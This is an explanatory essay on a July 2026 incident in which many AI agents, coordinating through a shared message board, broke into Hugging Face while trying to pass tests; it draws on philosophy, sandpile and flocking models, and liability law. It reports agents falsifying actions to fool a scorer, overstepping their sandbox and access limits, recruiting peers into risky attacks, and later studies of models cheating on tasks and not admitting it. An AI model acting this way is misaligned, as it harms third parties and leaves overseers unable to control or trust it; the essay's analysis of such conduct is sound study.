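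Woodward, an outside expert quoted in Scientific American, was struck by how the system combined several weaknesses and kept pursuing its objective. The magazine took that objective to be stealing the answers, while Wijk and colleagues later thought that understanding the scorer mattered more. Either could be a means of passing the test, which is the aim that best fits the behaviour as a whole. The agents continued even after they could work out the flag, which suggests that stealing the answers was not their final goal. Wanting to pass the test doesn't have to be malicious. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour far outside OpenAI's intentions, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

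Some of the agents' behavior fits the goal description less well. They put great effort into falsifying their actions but showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were recorded. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents ignored the problem, but suggest that it may have come from training, since OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought. A perfect planner would have dealt with both parts of the imagined obstacle, though a person in a hurry might have dealt with only one, as the agents did.

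### Would the truth have stopped them?

Raphaël Millière, the philosopher who accepted talk of the agents' beliefs but not of their civilizations, also made a testable claim. He argued that the agents would have stopped their attacks if they had known that nobody would check how they got the flag. They could already work out the flag, so if they only wanted to pass, telling them this should have removed their reason for attacking anything.

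The way the attack faded offers some support for this. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity by the morning of 12 July partly to a lack of results that would help trick the scorer. But a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, including all the central coordinators the investigators identified, so it is hard to say how much the lack of results contributed.

There is also reason for doubt, because some agents kept helping the group after giving up hope of passing their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found them generally inclined to help their "peers". An agent that learned the truth might have passed its own task and still continued the attack to help the others. If everyone on the board had learned the truth, this motive should have disappeared too.

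An experiment would need a sealed copy of the original conditions, with imitation companies in place of real ones. The researchers would tell some groups of agents that the scorer compares only the flag. They would give other groups a message of the same length about something irrelevant, such as file names, because any new message might distract the agents. Each group would have its own message board, and because agents on a board influence one another, a board with 1,200 agents would count as one trial.

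Ten boards could be enough if the effect is as strong as Millière's claim implies. Suppose the researchers choose five boards at random to receive the truth, and the agents on those five boards stop while the others continue. There are 252 ways to choose five boards from ten, so the probability of this match by chance is 1 in 252, or about 0.4 per cent. The researchers would also have to confirm that the agents believed the message, since an agent that suspected a trick might keep looking for the second check.

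A further set of boards could test the puzzle about written reasoning. The researchers could tell the agents on these boards that the scorer also reads their reasoning. An agent trying to pass should then start to disguise its reasoning, but an agent with only a trained habit of falsifying its actions should not.

This experiment is difficult to run because most of the attackers ran on OpenAI's internal research model. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to research. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it may not have learned the same habits, so a result with Sol would be useful evidence about Sol but might not apply to the internal model. Only OpenAI could arrange the experiment that would settle Millière's claim about the July agents.

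Even a clear success would be only partly reassuring, because the agents that stopped would probably have submitted a flag they had obtained against the rules. They would have left Hugging Face alone because there was an easier way to cheat.

### The ball that rolls during training

Comparing AI to something that runs downhill is much more accurate for training than for a trained system. The standard training method is gradient descent, in which a program measures the error produced by the model's current settings, calculates which small change would reduce it fastest, makes that change and repeats. If the error is pictured as height, the settings move like a ball rolling down a slope.

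Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of 2. Its error for a guess x is (x² − 2)², which is zero when the guess is right, and the slope of the error is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts with a guess of 1, where the slope is −4. It multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from the guess, which gives 1.004. After many steps it settles at about 1.41421. If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84 and the next guess is 2.916, so the program heads back towards the same answer. But if somebody changes it to −1, the program settles at about −1.41421, just as a ball pushed over a ridge rolls into the next valley.

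Training a language model is like letting a ball roll downhill, except that it adjusts billions of numbers at once. Each adjustment depends only on the slope at the current point, and the procedure doesn't plan a route. But the trained model corresponds to the place where the ball comes to rest, and the way training reached that place doesn't settle what the model does when it runs.

Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of walled grids, each with a gap in a different part of the wall, and count its failures to reach the goal as error. A network that always heads straight for the goal will often get stuck, so it has a much higher error than one that finds the gap wherever it is. Training reduces error without looking ahead, much as a boulder rolls downhill, but it may therefore produce a network that moves away from the goal when it needs to get around the wall. If the gap had been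 in row D on every grid, a network that always went through row D would have scored just as well. The engineers would have to move the gap to tell that network from a planner.

Seth's comparison of the July agents to water on a slope merges the process that produced them with their own behavior. That process was something like a rolling ball, but it doesn't follow that the agents behaved like one. Evolution also doesn't plan ahead, but it produced the frog that swims down to get out of the jar.

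### Strong search without an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 LessWrong post, argues that an AI system may not be safe even if it fails these tests for agency. In its main example, a user asks a language model how to get a lot of paperclips quickly. The model only answers questions and has no goal of acting on the world. But it is so good at finding effective answers that it writes a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries out the replies. The user runs the program and now has an agent that pursues paperclips, though the model itself never had that goal.

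According to this argument, the danger comes from the strength of the search for effective answers, and agents are just one of the things such a search can find. Suppose there are a million plans for finishing a job, and a thousand of them involve breaking into somebody's computer. A weak search that looks at ten plans at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a break-in. If the fastest plan involves a break-in, a search that examines every plan and picks the fastest will always choose it, even if the search has no desires and can't act on its own.

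A programmer can write a basic agent loop in an afternoon, which lets a model that only answers questions take actions. Even if a company sells only a question-answering model and avoids the word "agent", its customers can still add the loop themselves.

The argument is weaker if it means that agency makes no difference. Somebody still has to run the program, and a person who reads it first may notice what it does. A written plan also can't respond when its first step fails. If the computer's owner fixes the weakness it relied on, the plan stops working, while an agent can look for another. Before the July break-in, training had strongly favoured success on tests, and the loop let the agents keep trying after each failure. Without tools, the model couldn't have broken in, even if it had been just as good at thinking of a way to do it.

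### Is there a fact about what is an agent?

A sceptic may say that definitions of "agent" disagree because they are not about anything real. "Agent" may be more like "weed", which only means a plant that a gardener doesn't want, than like "gold", which names a natural kind. A natural kind is a group that exists whether or not anybody has a word for it.

Orseau and colleagues call the probability that a system is an agent subjective, because it depends on what the observer knows and which descriptions they consider. In one of their tests, a triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The triangle was much more likely to be an agent than a device if the agent description allowed for a change of goal, and much less likely if it didn't. Kenton and colleagues admit that what counts as a decision or a goal in their method depends on which features of the situation the researcher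 includes.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the criticism further by examining a measure of goal-directedness from Matt MacDermott, one of the researchers behind *Discovering Agents*, and his colleagues. It finds that the measure gives strange results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others. Looking for goals inside a network is also difficult, because researchers must decide which internal patterns count as goals. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who complained in 1995 that the word "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". They distinguished a weak notion, which requires independence, interaction with other agents, timely responses and initiative, from a stronger one that adds properties such as belief and intention.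 The July agents clearly met the weak notion, but people still argue about the stronger one.

Flint accepts that there is no sharp line. He places the ball in the valley and the robot that lifts it over a barrier at different points on one scale, where systems higher up can cope with more kinds of disturbance. This seems the best answer to the sceptic. "Weed" is not a natural kind, but a gardener still needs to know that bindweed grows back from a piece of root. Likewise, someone who has to contain an AI system doesn't need to decide whether it is an agent. They can ask which blocked routes it gets around and how much effort it spends before giving up.

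Engineers can test whether a system works around obstacles by blocking routes one at a time, but they can only block the routes they have thought of. A system may also stop at every obstacle in a test because it has detected that it is being tested.

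## Coordination without a coordinator: avalanches, flocks and organisations

An engineer can test one AI agent thoroughly and still not know what a thousand agents will do when each can affect the others. People use avalanches to explain emergent coordination, which is joint behaviour that nobody planned and no central controller directs. A snow slope can hold through weeks of snowfall and then give way under one skier, because each patch that fails shifts its load onto the patches around it. The comparison has three parts: a small trigger, a threshold below which nothing happens, and a cascade that spreads by itself.

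### The sandpile model

The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published the best-known model of such cascades in 1987. It is a grid of squares, each holding some grains of sand. A square topples when it holds four or more grains, giving one to each of its four neighbours. When a square at the border topples, some of its grains fall off the grid. The model adds one grain at a time, and only after all toppling has stopped.

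The table follows one grain on a grid of three rows and three columns.

| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 3 2 | 1 3 3 | 0 2 1 |
| A grain lands on the centre | 2 3 2 | 1 4 3 | 0 2 1 |
| The centre topples | 2 4 2 | 2 0 4 | 0 3 1 |
| The top middle square topples | 3 0 3 | 2 1 4 | 0 3 1 |
| The right middle square topples | 3 0 4 | 2 2 0 | 0 3 2 |
| The top right corner topples | 3 1 0 | 2 2 1 | 0 3 2 |

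The grain caused four topplings and sent four grains off the grid. If it had landed in the bottom left corner, it would have caused none. The size of the slide depends on how many squares were already close to four grains, so nobody can judge the size from the trigger.

As more grains land, the pile reaches a state in which most grains do very little but an occasional one sets off a slide across the whole grid. Physicists call this self-organised criticality because the pile gets there without anyone adjusting it. Experimenters have seen the effect in piles of rice, which has longer grains, but real sand often behaves differently, so the model needs checking even for sand.

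The physicist Deepak Dhar later proved that the order of toppling doesn't affect the final grid. In the example, two squares were ready to topple after the centre did, and the result would have been the same whichever went first. For AI agents, order probably does matter. An agent that reads a warning and then an invitation may behave differently from one that reads the invitation first and acts on it before seeing the warning.

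### How far a cascade spreads

The branching ratio, R, is the average number of further units that each unit sets off. The first unit sets off R others on average, those set off R² between them, and so on. If R is below one, the expected size of the whole cascade is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

This gives 10 units at R = 0.9 and 100 units at R = 0.99. A system that seems well under control can therefore become ten times as dangerous after a change that is hard to notice.

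If R is above one, the sum has no limit, though a particular cascade may still die out. Suppose each unit has a 60 per cent chance of setting off two others and otherwise sets off none, so that R is 1.2. Two thirds of the cascades that start from one unit die out, and the rest grow until they run out of units. An engineer who ran two trials would have a 44 per cent chance of seeing both die out.

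The attack on Hugging Face spread like a cascade. Wijk and colleagues found that participation among the agents on the message board rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed that a way in worked. But it would be hard to estimate R from the board's growth. After three hours 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours only 76 had, so the early growth was slowing. Many more agents joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched new sets of them, so counting members would have overstated recruitment.

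Agents also differ from grains because they can see what others are doing. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this can cause a cascade in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually everybody is rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter now needs two, the riot stops at a single person, although the crowd has hardly changed.

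Copies of one model may have much the same threshold. If every member of a crowd joins a riot only after ten others have, nine rioters draw in nobody and a tenth brings in everyone at once. One of the July agents came close to stating a threshold when it noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". However, the agents had just learned that a way in worked, so the jump to 90 per cent might instead have happened because each acted on that news, regardless of how many others had joined.

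### Three rules for a flock

An avalanche ends when the snow comes to rest, whereas a flock of birds can stay together for hours and keep changing direction. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987), the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that three rules are enough to make simulated birds fly like this: each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and steers towards the middle of the group around it. No bird needs to know the shape of the flock or where it is going. If one swerves away from a hawk, its neighbours turn to match it, then their neighbours do the same, so the flock avoids a hawk that most of the birds never saw.

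Salvaggio's *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* compared AI agents to a flock in February 2026, five months before the break-in. The name extends the older "stochastic parrot" to many interacting parrots, which Salvaggio compares to high-speed share-trading algorithms. He worries that errors "stack up invisibly until something cracks the facade". For example, a rural town might use AI-written code to schedule its rubbish collections, then find that the program has been sending the requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night.

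Salvaggio used the term again in his Cybernetic Forests essay on the July incident, partly to discourage people from speaking of a "hivemind". The Making Science Public blog post *Stochastic flock* points out that birds have no obvious leader, but some systems of AI agents include software that directs the others. It also quotes a commenter who asked, "What does the flock know that no parrot could?" The commenter thought the flock metaphor implied something the parrot metaphor had ruled out, that the whole can do what its parts cannot.

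Salvaggio could reply that a flock's shape is something new but not a mind. That is a good answer to anyone who infers a mind from the coordination, but then calling agents a flock implies no limit on what they can achieve together.

The metaphor also fails to distinguish influence from similarity. Birds turn together because they watch one another, but a thousand alarm clocks with the same fault will all ring an hour late without affecting one another. Salvaggio's point that "1,200 agents" meant one model run 1,200 times makes the agents more like the clocks than the birds. An engineer needs to know which is at work, because preventing contact would break up a flock but would not correct a shared fault.

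### Notes left in shared storage

Ants can influence one another without meeting. A foraging ant leaves a scent on its way back to the nest, and other ants follow the scent and add to it, so the scent along a good route grows stronger. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists equivalents for language models, such as a shared document that one agent writes and another extends.

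Francis Heylighen divided stigmergy into four parts, which *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) summarises as an agent, a medium, a trace and a rule that links traces to later actions. All four were present in July. The medium was a shared storage service, and the traces were the entries agents left in it. At first these were by-products of the agents' work, like footprints. Then one agent left a request for help, which was more like a scent trail because it was meant to influence whoever found it. The rule was that an agent stuck on an impossible task would read such notes and often reply.

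As the board grew, it became less like an ant trail. An ant leaves its scent for any ant that passes, but Wijk and colleagues classified nearly 25,000 of about 63,000 messages as addressed to particular agents.

In November 2026, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested how little it takes for agents to coordinate through traces. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and storage that the instructions described as its own scratch space. But all four shared the storage, and nobody told them that other agents existed. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number it did not have. Another agent could work out that number, 39, but did not have the 34. Each saved its number, checked the storage again, found the other number and submitted the correct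 answer, 1,326.

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. In the two versions, both agents got the right answer in 49 and 47 of 50 runs, but they never did when each agent's storage was private. When the instructions for the model GPT-6 Astra included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 of 50, because they looked only at the start, when the storage was still empty. The agents' success therefore depended on the order of events, which doesn't matter in a sandpile.

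The experiment does not show that the agents wanted to cooperate, or even that they knew other agents were there. Entries carried no author's name, so an agent could have thought the missing number came from its own earlier work. Abrahamsson and colleagues also warn that an agent can read an entry without using it. In the same run, an agent with a different problem opened an entry that another agent had overwritten, saw that the number was wrong and submitted its own answer. The July agents, by contrast, wrote openly about having found others.

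### A thousand copies of one model

Similarity between copies can produce joint behaviour without any shared storage. Salvaggio cites research on open-ended writing as evidence for this. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. A program scored the similarity of the responses on a scale where unrelated pairs usually fell between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their responses said that time is a river.

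*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores are less striking than they look. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so they score highly even if one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs measured by Jiang and colleagues exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody has measured whether people's answers to the same question would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

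For AI agents, similarity within one model matters more than similarity between models. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the within-model measurement, with an average of 0.805, but they dispute how to interpret it. No one can convert a similarity score for metaphors into the chance that two agents will make the same mistake in a computer system, but the consequences of shared mistakes are easy to calculate.

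If 1,000 units each fail on one day in a thousand, independently of one another, they average one failure a day. A group of 1,000 copies that all fail together on one day in a thousand has the same average.

| On a given day | Independent units | Copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that more than ten fail | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
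| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10^3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The copies seem more reliable, since on 999 days out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong. An operator who has watched them for a year has probably never seen a failure, and the first one will involve every copy. Using some copies to check the others would not help, because the checkers would fail on the same day. Real AI agents fall somewhere between the two columns, because their tasks and texts differ. Similarity also helps the operator, because a repair that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

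The July record shows both similarity and influence. On 9 July one agent set up a mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Later still, an agent found a third agent's mailbox seven minutes after it was set up and copied the arrangement. The agent that started the board mistook influence for similarity, thinking that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time when it had in fact inspired them.

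Similarity can also prevent agents from working together. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for a way to tell an integrated group of agents from a mere collection. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the game Riedl used, in which ten agents each propose a whole number and the total has to match a hidden target. They cannot see one another's numbers and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

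Suppose ten agents have a target of 100 and each says 8, for a total of 80. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 4, the total becomes 120. If all then subtract 4, they are back at 80, and the cycle can repeat forever. They would succeed if just five of them added 4. Riedl found that giving each agent a different persona created stable differences between them. But performance improved only when the agents both differed and adjusted to a common aim, which is roughly what people mean by dividing up work.

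### Roles, vetoes and a missing owner

Unlike snow grains, the July agents divided labour. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that took over from the board's founder and decided to build a way of delegating work and "not own everything". While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it, sometimes through several others. It told some agents to act as recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to take part in risky experiments.

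These roles seem to have come from the agents' circumstances. The founder and the coordinator had the same task, but the coordinator had a much larger remaining budget, so it made sense for the founder to hand over its notes and for the coordinator to plan ahead. An agent with almost no budget left had less to lose from an experiment. This would explain how runs of the same model could behave so differently, and why comparing them to identical clocks is too simple.

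The agents also developed rules. "HOLD" asked others to leave something alone, and "VETO" blocked a proposal. Once, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not answer. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only one agent was supposed to write there. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. The responsible agent later returned and thanked it. The rules did not always work so well. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier proposal, received none and carried on. Yet another found that its work had changed despite a HOLD, and suspected that somebody reckless or malicious was responsible.

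A square with four grains always topples, and Reynolds's birds turn without asking permission, so neither model accounts well for an incident in which an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent and dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agents may only have been imitating the offices described in their training text when they talked of owners and vetoes, but the veto still changed what the first agent did.

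Agents joined the attack in a much less organised way. The coordinator of the earlier projects was not one of the attack's main leaders. An AI system labelled 100 agents' reasons for joining, and only 25 of those agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. After joining, agents often specialised in what they called "lanes", and new coordinators began to assign these lanes. If the labels are roughly right, an avalanche is a reasonable comparison for how the agents joined, but an organisation is a better one for how they worked afterwards.

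### Minsky's society and the risks that need a group

Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, also asks whether hundreds of interacting agents can do something complex that none of them would be likely to manage alone. He draws on *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, also called agents. Each does something so simple that it "needs no mind or thought at all", and intelligence comes from the way they are joined together. Ananthaswamy does not claim that the July agents formed a mind of this kind.

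He thinks this is plausible because insects do it. Termites a few millimetres long build nests six or seven metres high, and a colony of 20 million ants can maintain tens of kilometres of trails. He also reports that researchers in Canada and Germany showed mathematically that simple agents following simple rules, like bees in a swarm, can be equivalent to one larger agent learning from many environments at once.

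Unlike Minsky's parts or the termites in a colony, each July agent could already write programs and plan. Wijk and colleagues believe that working together gave these agents more than speed, and that agents using the board reached some results that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One obstacle for a lone agent was that it stopped running when it submitted its answer, so however clever it was, it could never observe how the scorer treated that answer. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped, and others used it.

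*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of risk, both present in this example. One is the combination of a single agent with its tools, memory and surroundings. The other is interaction, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. In July, a single agent with internet access found the exposed login credentials, and it could have done so without the message board. The pressure on agents to sacrifice their own tasks, however, had to come from other agents. Closing the board would have removed that pressure but left the credentials exposed.

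To find out which source is responsible, Pierucci and colleagues recommend changing one feature of the interaction at a time, such as who can see whose output or how alike the agents are. Their example is a study of herding in which agents chose items from a 48-item news feed. The researchers shuffled the order each time and varied whether agents could see how many "likes" an item had. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few places. Likes made a difference only among those items, and a large number had no more effect than a small one. If the order had stayed the same, the agents could have chosen the same stories just by starting at the top, and an observer might have thought they were following one another.

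### Telling a cascade from a flock or an organisation

Researchers can test the three pictures with the same method, starting by running the agents with no connection between them. Any behaviour that remains comes from the agents' similarity or their tools, so explaining it requires no theory of groups. For the behaviour that disappears, the pictures predict different responses to further changes.

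| Change | Cascade | Flock | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the first few agents that act | It may never start | Little effect | Others may start the work |
| Stop the agents that assign the most work | No more effect than stopping others with as many contacts | Little effect | Work stalls or agents duplicate it until others take over |
| Hide who wrote each message | No effect | No effect | Assignments and vetoes lose much of their force |
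| Let agents see only a few others | Slower spread | Separate groups may drift apart | Large projects break up |

A grain of sand responds to weight wherever it comes from, but the July record contains some evidence that agents cared whether an instruction came from the agent it named. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and caused an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign messages with a cryptographic code that others could check. By the end of the day at least 19 of them had set up signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages. This was a tiny share of the board's traffic, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

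The evidence about the coordinators is weaker, because many other agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. To test the coordinators' effect properly, the researchers would need to stop only the coordinators on some boards and, on other, separate boards, stop the same number of equally active agents that assigned no work. If activity fell by the same amount in both cases, the other agents probably did not need the coordinators' orders.

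## Who answers for the harm: natural disaster, faulty product or culprit

When a boulder crushes a parked car, the owner usually puts it down to bad luck. If the brakes fail, the owner blames the manufacturer, and if somebody smashes the window, the owner wants the police to find the vandal. People who compare AI to a natural force, a machine or a rogue agent often assign blame in the same way, so the break-in at Hugging Face becomes nobody's fault, OpenAI's fault or the agents' own fault. These conclusions don't follow as easily as they seem to, and somebody is often at fault even when a boulder does the damage.

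### What makes a disaster

After an earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon in 1755, the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that nature had not gathered twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys on that spot. He thought the city would have suffered far less if its people had lived further apart in lower buildings.

Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner used statistics to make a similar argument in a 1976 article, *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*. Large disasters had become more frequent over the previous half-century, but nothing suggested that the earth or the climate had become more violent. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, above all in poor countries. According to Kelman and Golding's *Unnatural hazards*, disaster researchers now commonly hold that a hazard such as an earthquake becomes a disaster only when people are vulnerable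 to it, so the disaster isn't natural even if the hazard is.

Two earthquakes in 2010 show the difference building standards can make. In January, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti, and estimates of the death toll range from under 100,000 to over 300,000. In September, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Christchurch, New Zealand, and no collapsing building killed anyone. Building standards explain only part of the gap, because the New Zealand earthquake was further from a major city and came before dawn, when the streets were empty. The following February, a smaller earthquake much closer to Christchurch killed 185 people.

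The same reasoning applies more strongly to the July incident. Nobody makes an earthquake, but OpenAI trained the agents and ran the sandbox that failed to hold them, so it contributed to both the hazard and the vulnerability. Hugging Face had weaknesses too, and one could use this argument to blame the victim. The broadcaster KQED replies that Hugging Face's production database was no more open to the public than a bank vault is. A bank with a poor lock may share some of the blame for a robbery, but whoever sent the robbers is still responsible.

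### Reservoirs and hillsides

Courts dealt with dangerous things that have no minds long before computers existed. People usually have to pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Under strict liability, they have to pay even if they were careful. One of the best-known sources of strict liability is the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868).

John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but didn't seal them, and when the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbouring mine belonging to Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had known nothing about the shafts, but the House of Lords still held him liable. It approved Mr Justice Blackburn's rule, from the court below, that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Blackburn applied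 the rule to factory fumes as well as to cattle that eat a neighbour's corn, so liability doesn't depend on whether the thing that escapes wants anything.

Blackburn allowed an exception for an act of God, a natural event so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have guarded against it. The defence succeeded in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), in which an exceptional rainstorm burst the banks of a landowner's ornamental lakes and the flood swept away four bridges. It failed in a Scottish case of 1917, in which the town of Greenock had altered the course of a stream to make a children's paddling pool and extraordinary rain then flooded a railway company's property. The House of Lords held the town liable because the old channel would have carried the water away.

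The English Court of Appeal considered a case closer to the boulder in *Leakey v National Trust* (1980). The National Trust, a conservation charity, owned a steep natural mound in Somerset. After the dry summer of 1976, residents below saw a large crack open in the bank and warned the Trust, which denied responsibility. A few weeks later, earth and tree stumps fell onto their land. The court held the Trust liable because it had known of the danger and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the fall. By the same reasoning, a landowner may be liable for a boulder they never touched if they knew it was loose.

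Hugging Face could not win in court simply by citing these cases. The modern English version of the *Rylands* rule protects land, and it requires something to escape. *On the Loose* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation's commentary on the break-in, reports that the agents sent commands from OpenAI's computers but never copied themselves off them. Still, the cases show that taking the comparison with natural forces seriously means asking who kept the dangerous thing and what they knew.

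### Sixty-four days of warnings

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's disclosures to work out what its staff knew. Their timeline runs from 26 May to 29 July.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was active on a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Did not shut anything down |
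| 27 June | An alert led them to agents using an internal service as a message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert showed that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of that service | Made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face | Shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last active copy on 29 July |

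The timeline does not show that anyone at OpenAI expected an attack on another company, but English courts require a defendant to foresee only the kind of damage, not the exact accident. In 1993 the House of Lords excused a tannery whose spilled solvent had reached a water company's borehole more than a mile away, because nobody could have foreseen such damage at the time of the spills. By 7 July, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had evidence of forbidden internet access and of a service that had come under hostile control, so a break-in somewhere else was the same kind of event on a larger scale. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, went further a week after the company's announcement, treating the incident as bound to happen in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). Her view would be stronger evidence of foreseeability if it dated from before the break-in.

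### The maker of something that nobody designed

Comparing AI to a machine leads to the law on faulty products, and Florida was already using the language of that law before the break-in became public. The state attorney general's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing "the true nature and dangers of the product".

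Product law is harder to apply to the July agents because it mostly covers things that a company has sold or supplied. Most of the attackers ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Hugging Face was not its customer. It is also harder to show that a trained network is faulty. A bicycle with a cracked frame is faulty because it differs from the manufacturer's drawings, but a trained network has no such drawings, so a claimant would have to argue that the whole design was unreasonably dangerous and that a safer one was available.

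Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the lack of design drawings central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter titled "Grown, Not Crafted". Others have turned that phrase into the slogan "grown, not built". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that makers who don't understand what training produces cannot specify what they will get. They point to evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners.

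Salvaggio wants attention on the design decisions. He thinks the slogan helps the industry by shifting accountability from the people who designed the system to the system itself, and by leading lawmakers to write rules for the product while leaving the company alone. He notes that chief executives now publicly call for measures their companies had lobbied against.

Salvaggio is right that "we grew it" is no defence. In 1878 an English court made a burial board pay for a horse that had died after eating from a yew tree. The board had planted the yew in its cemetery, and the branches had spread over the railings into the next field. The board had chosen to plant a poisonous tree beside a meadow, even though nobody had designed the branches. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree, since they don't offer their argument as an excuse. They conclude that because makers can't tell what kind of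 AI will grow, nobody should grow one. They are right that a company could review every decision carefully and still end up with behaviour it hadn't asked for.

### How much do makers' choices matter?

The leading models misbehave at very different rates, whereas we would expect similar rates if training were beyond anyone's control. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One part measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) puts Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the other end of the range, at 62.8 per cent.

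Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Models from the same company can cheat at very different rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Differences in how careful companies are may therefore not fully explain how often their models cheat, even though the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

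We can't tell from these figures which choices caused the gap, because Gray Swan tested finished models, which differ in size, training data, rewards and many other respects. A model might score low because its training discouraged cheating, or because it recognises tests and behaves well in them. A low score also doesn't excuse weak containment. If a rate of 0.8 per cent carried over to 1,200 agents, about ten would cheat, and a note from one agent was enough to start the July message board.

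In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) isolated the effect of the choice of instructions by giving 22 models the same 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions (1,518 runs). With no warning against cheating, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0 per cent. The rate fell to 8.5 per cent under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more.

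The UK government's AI Security Institute also found unprompted cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. The institute regards its counts as minimums because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

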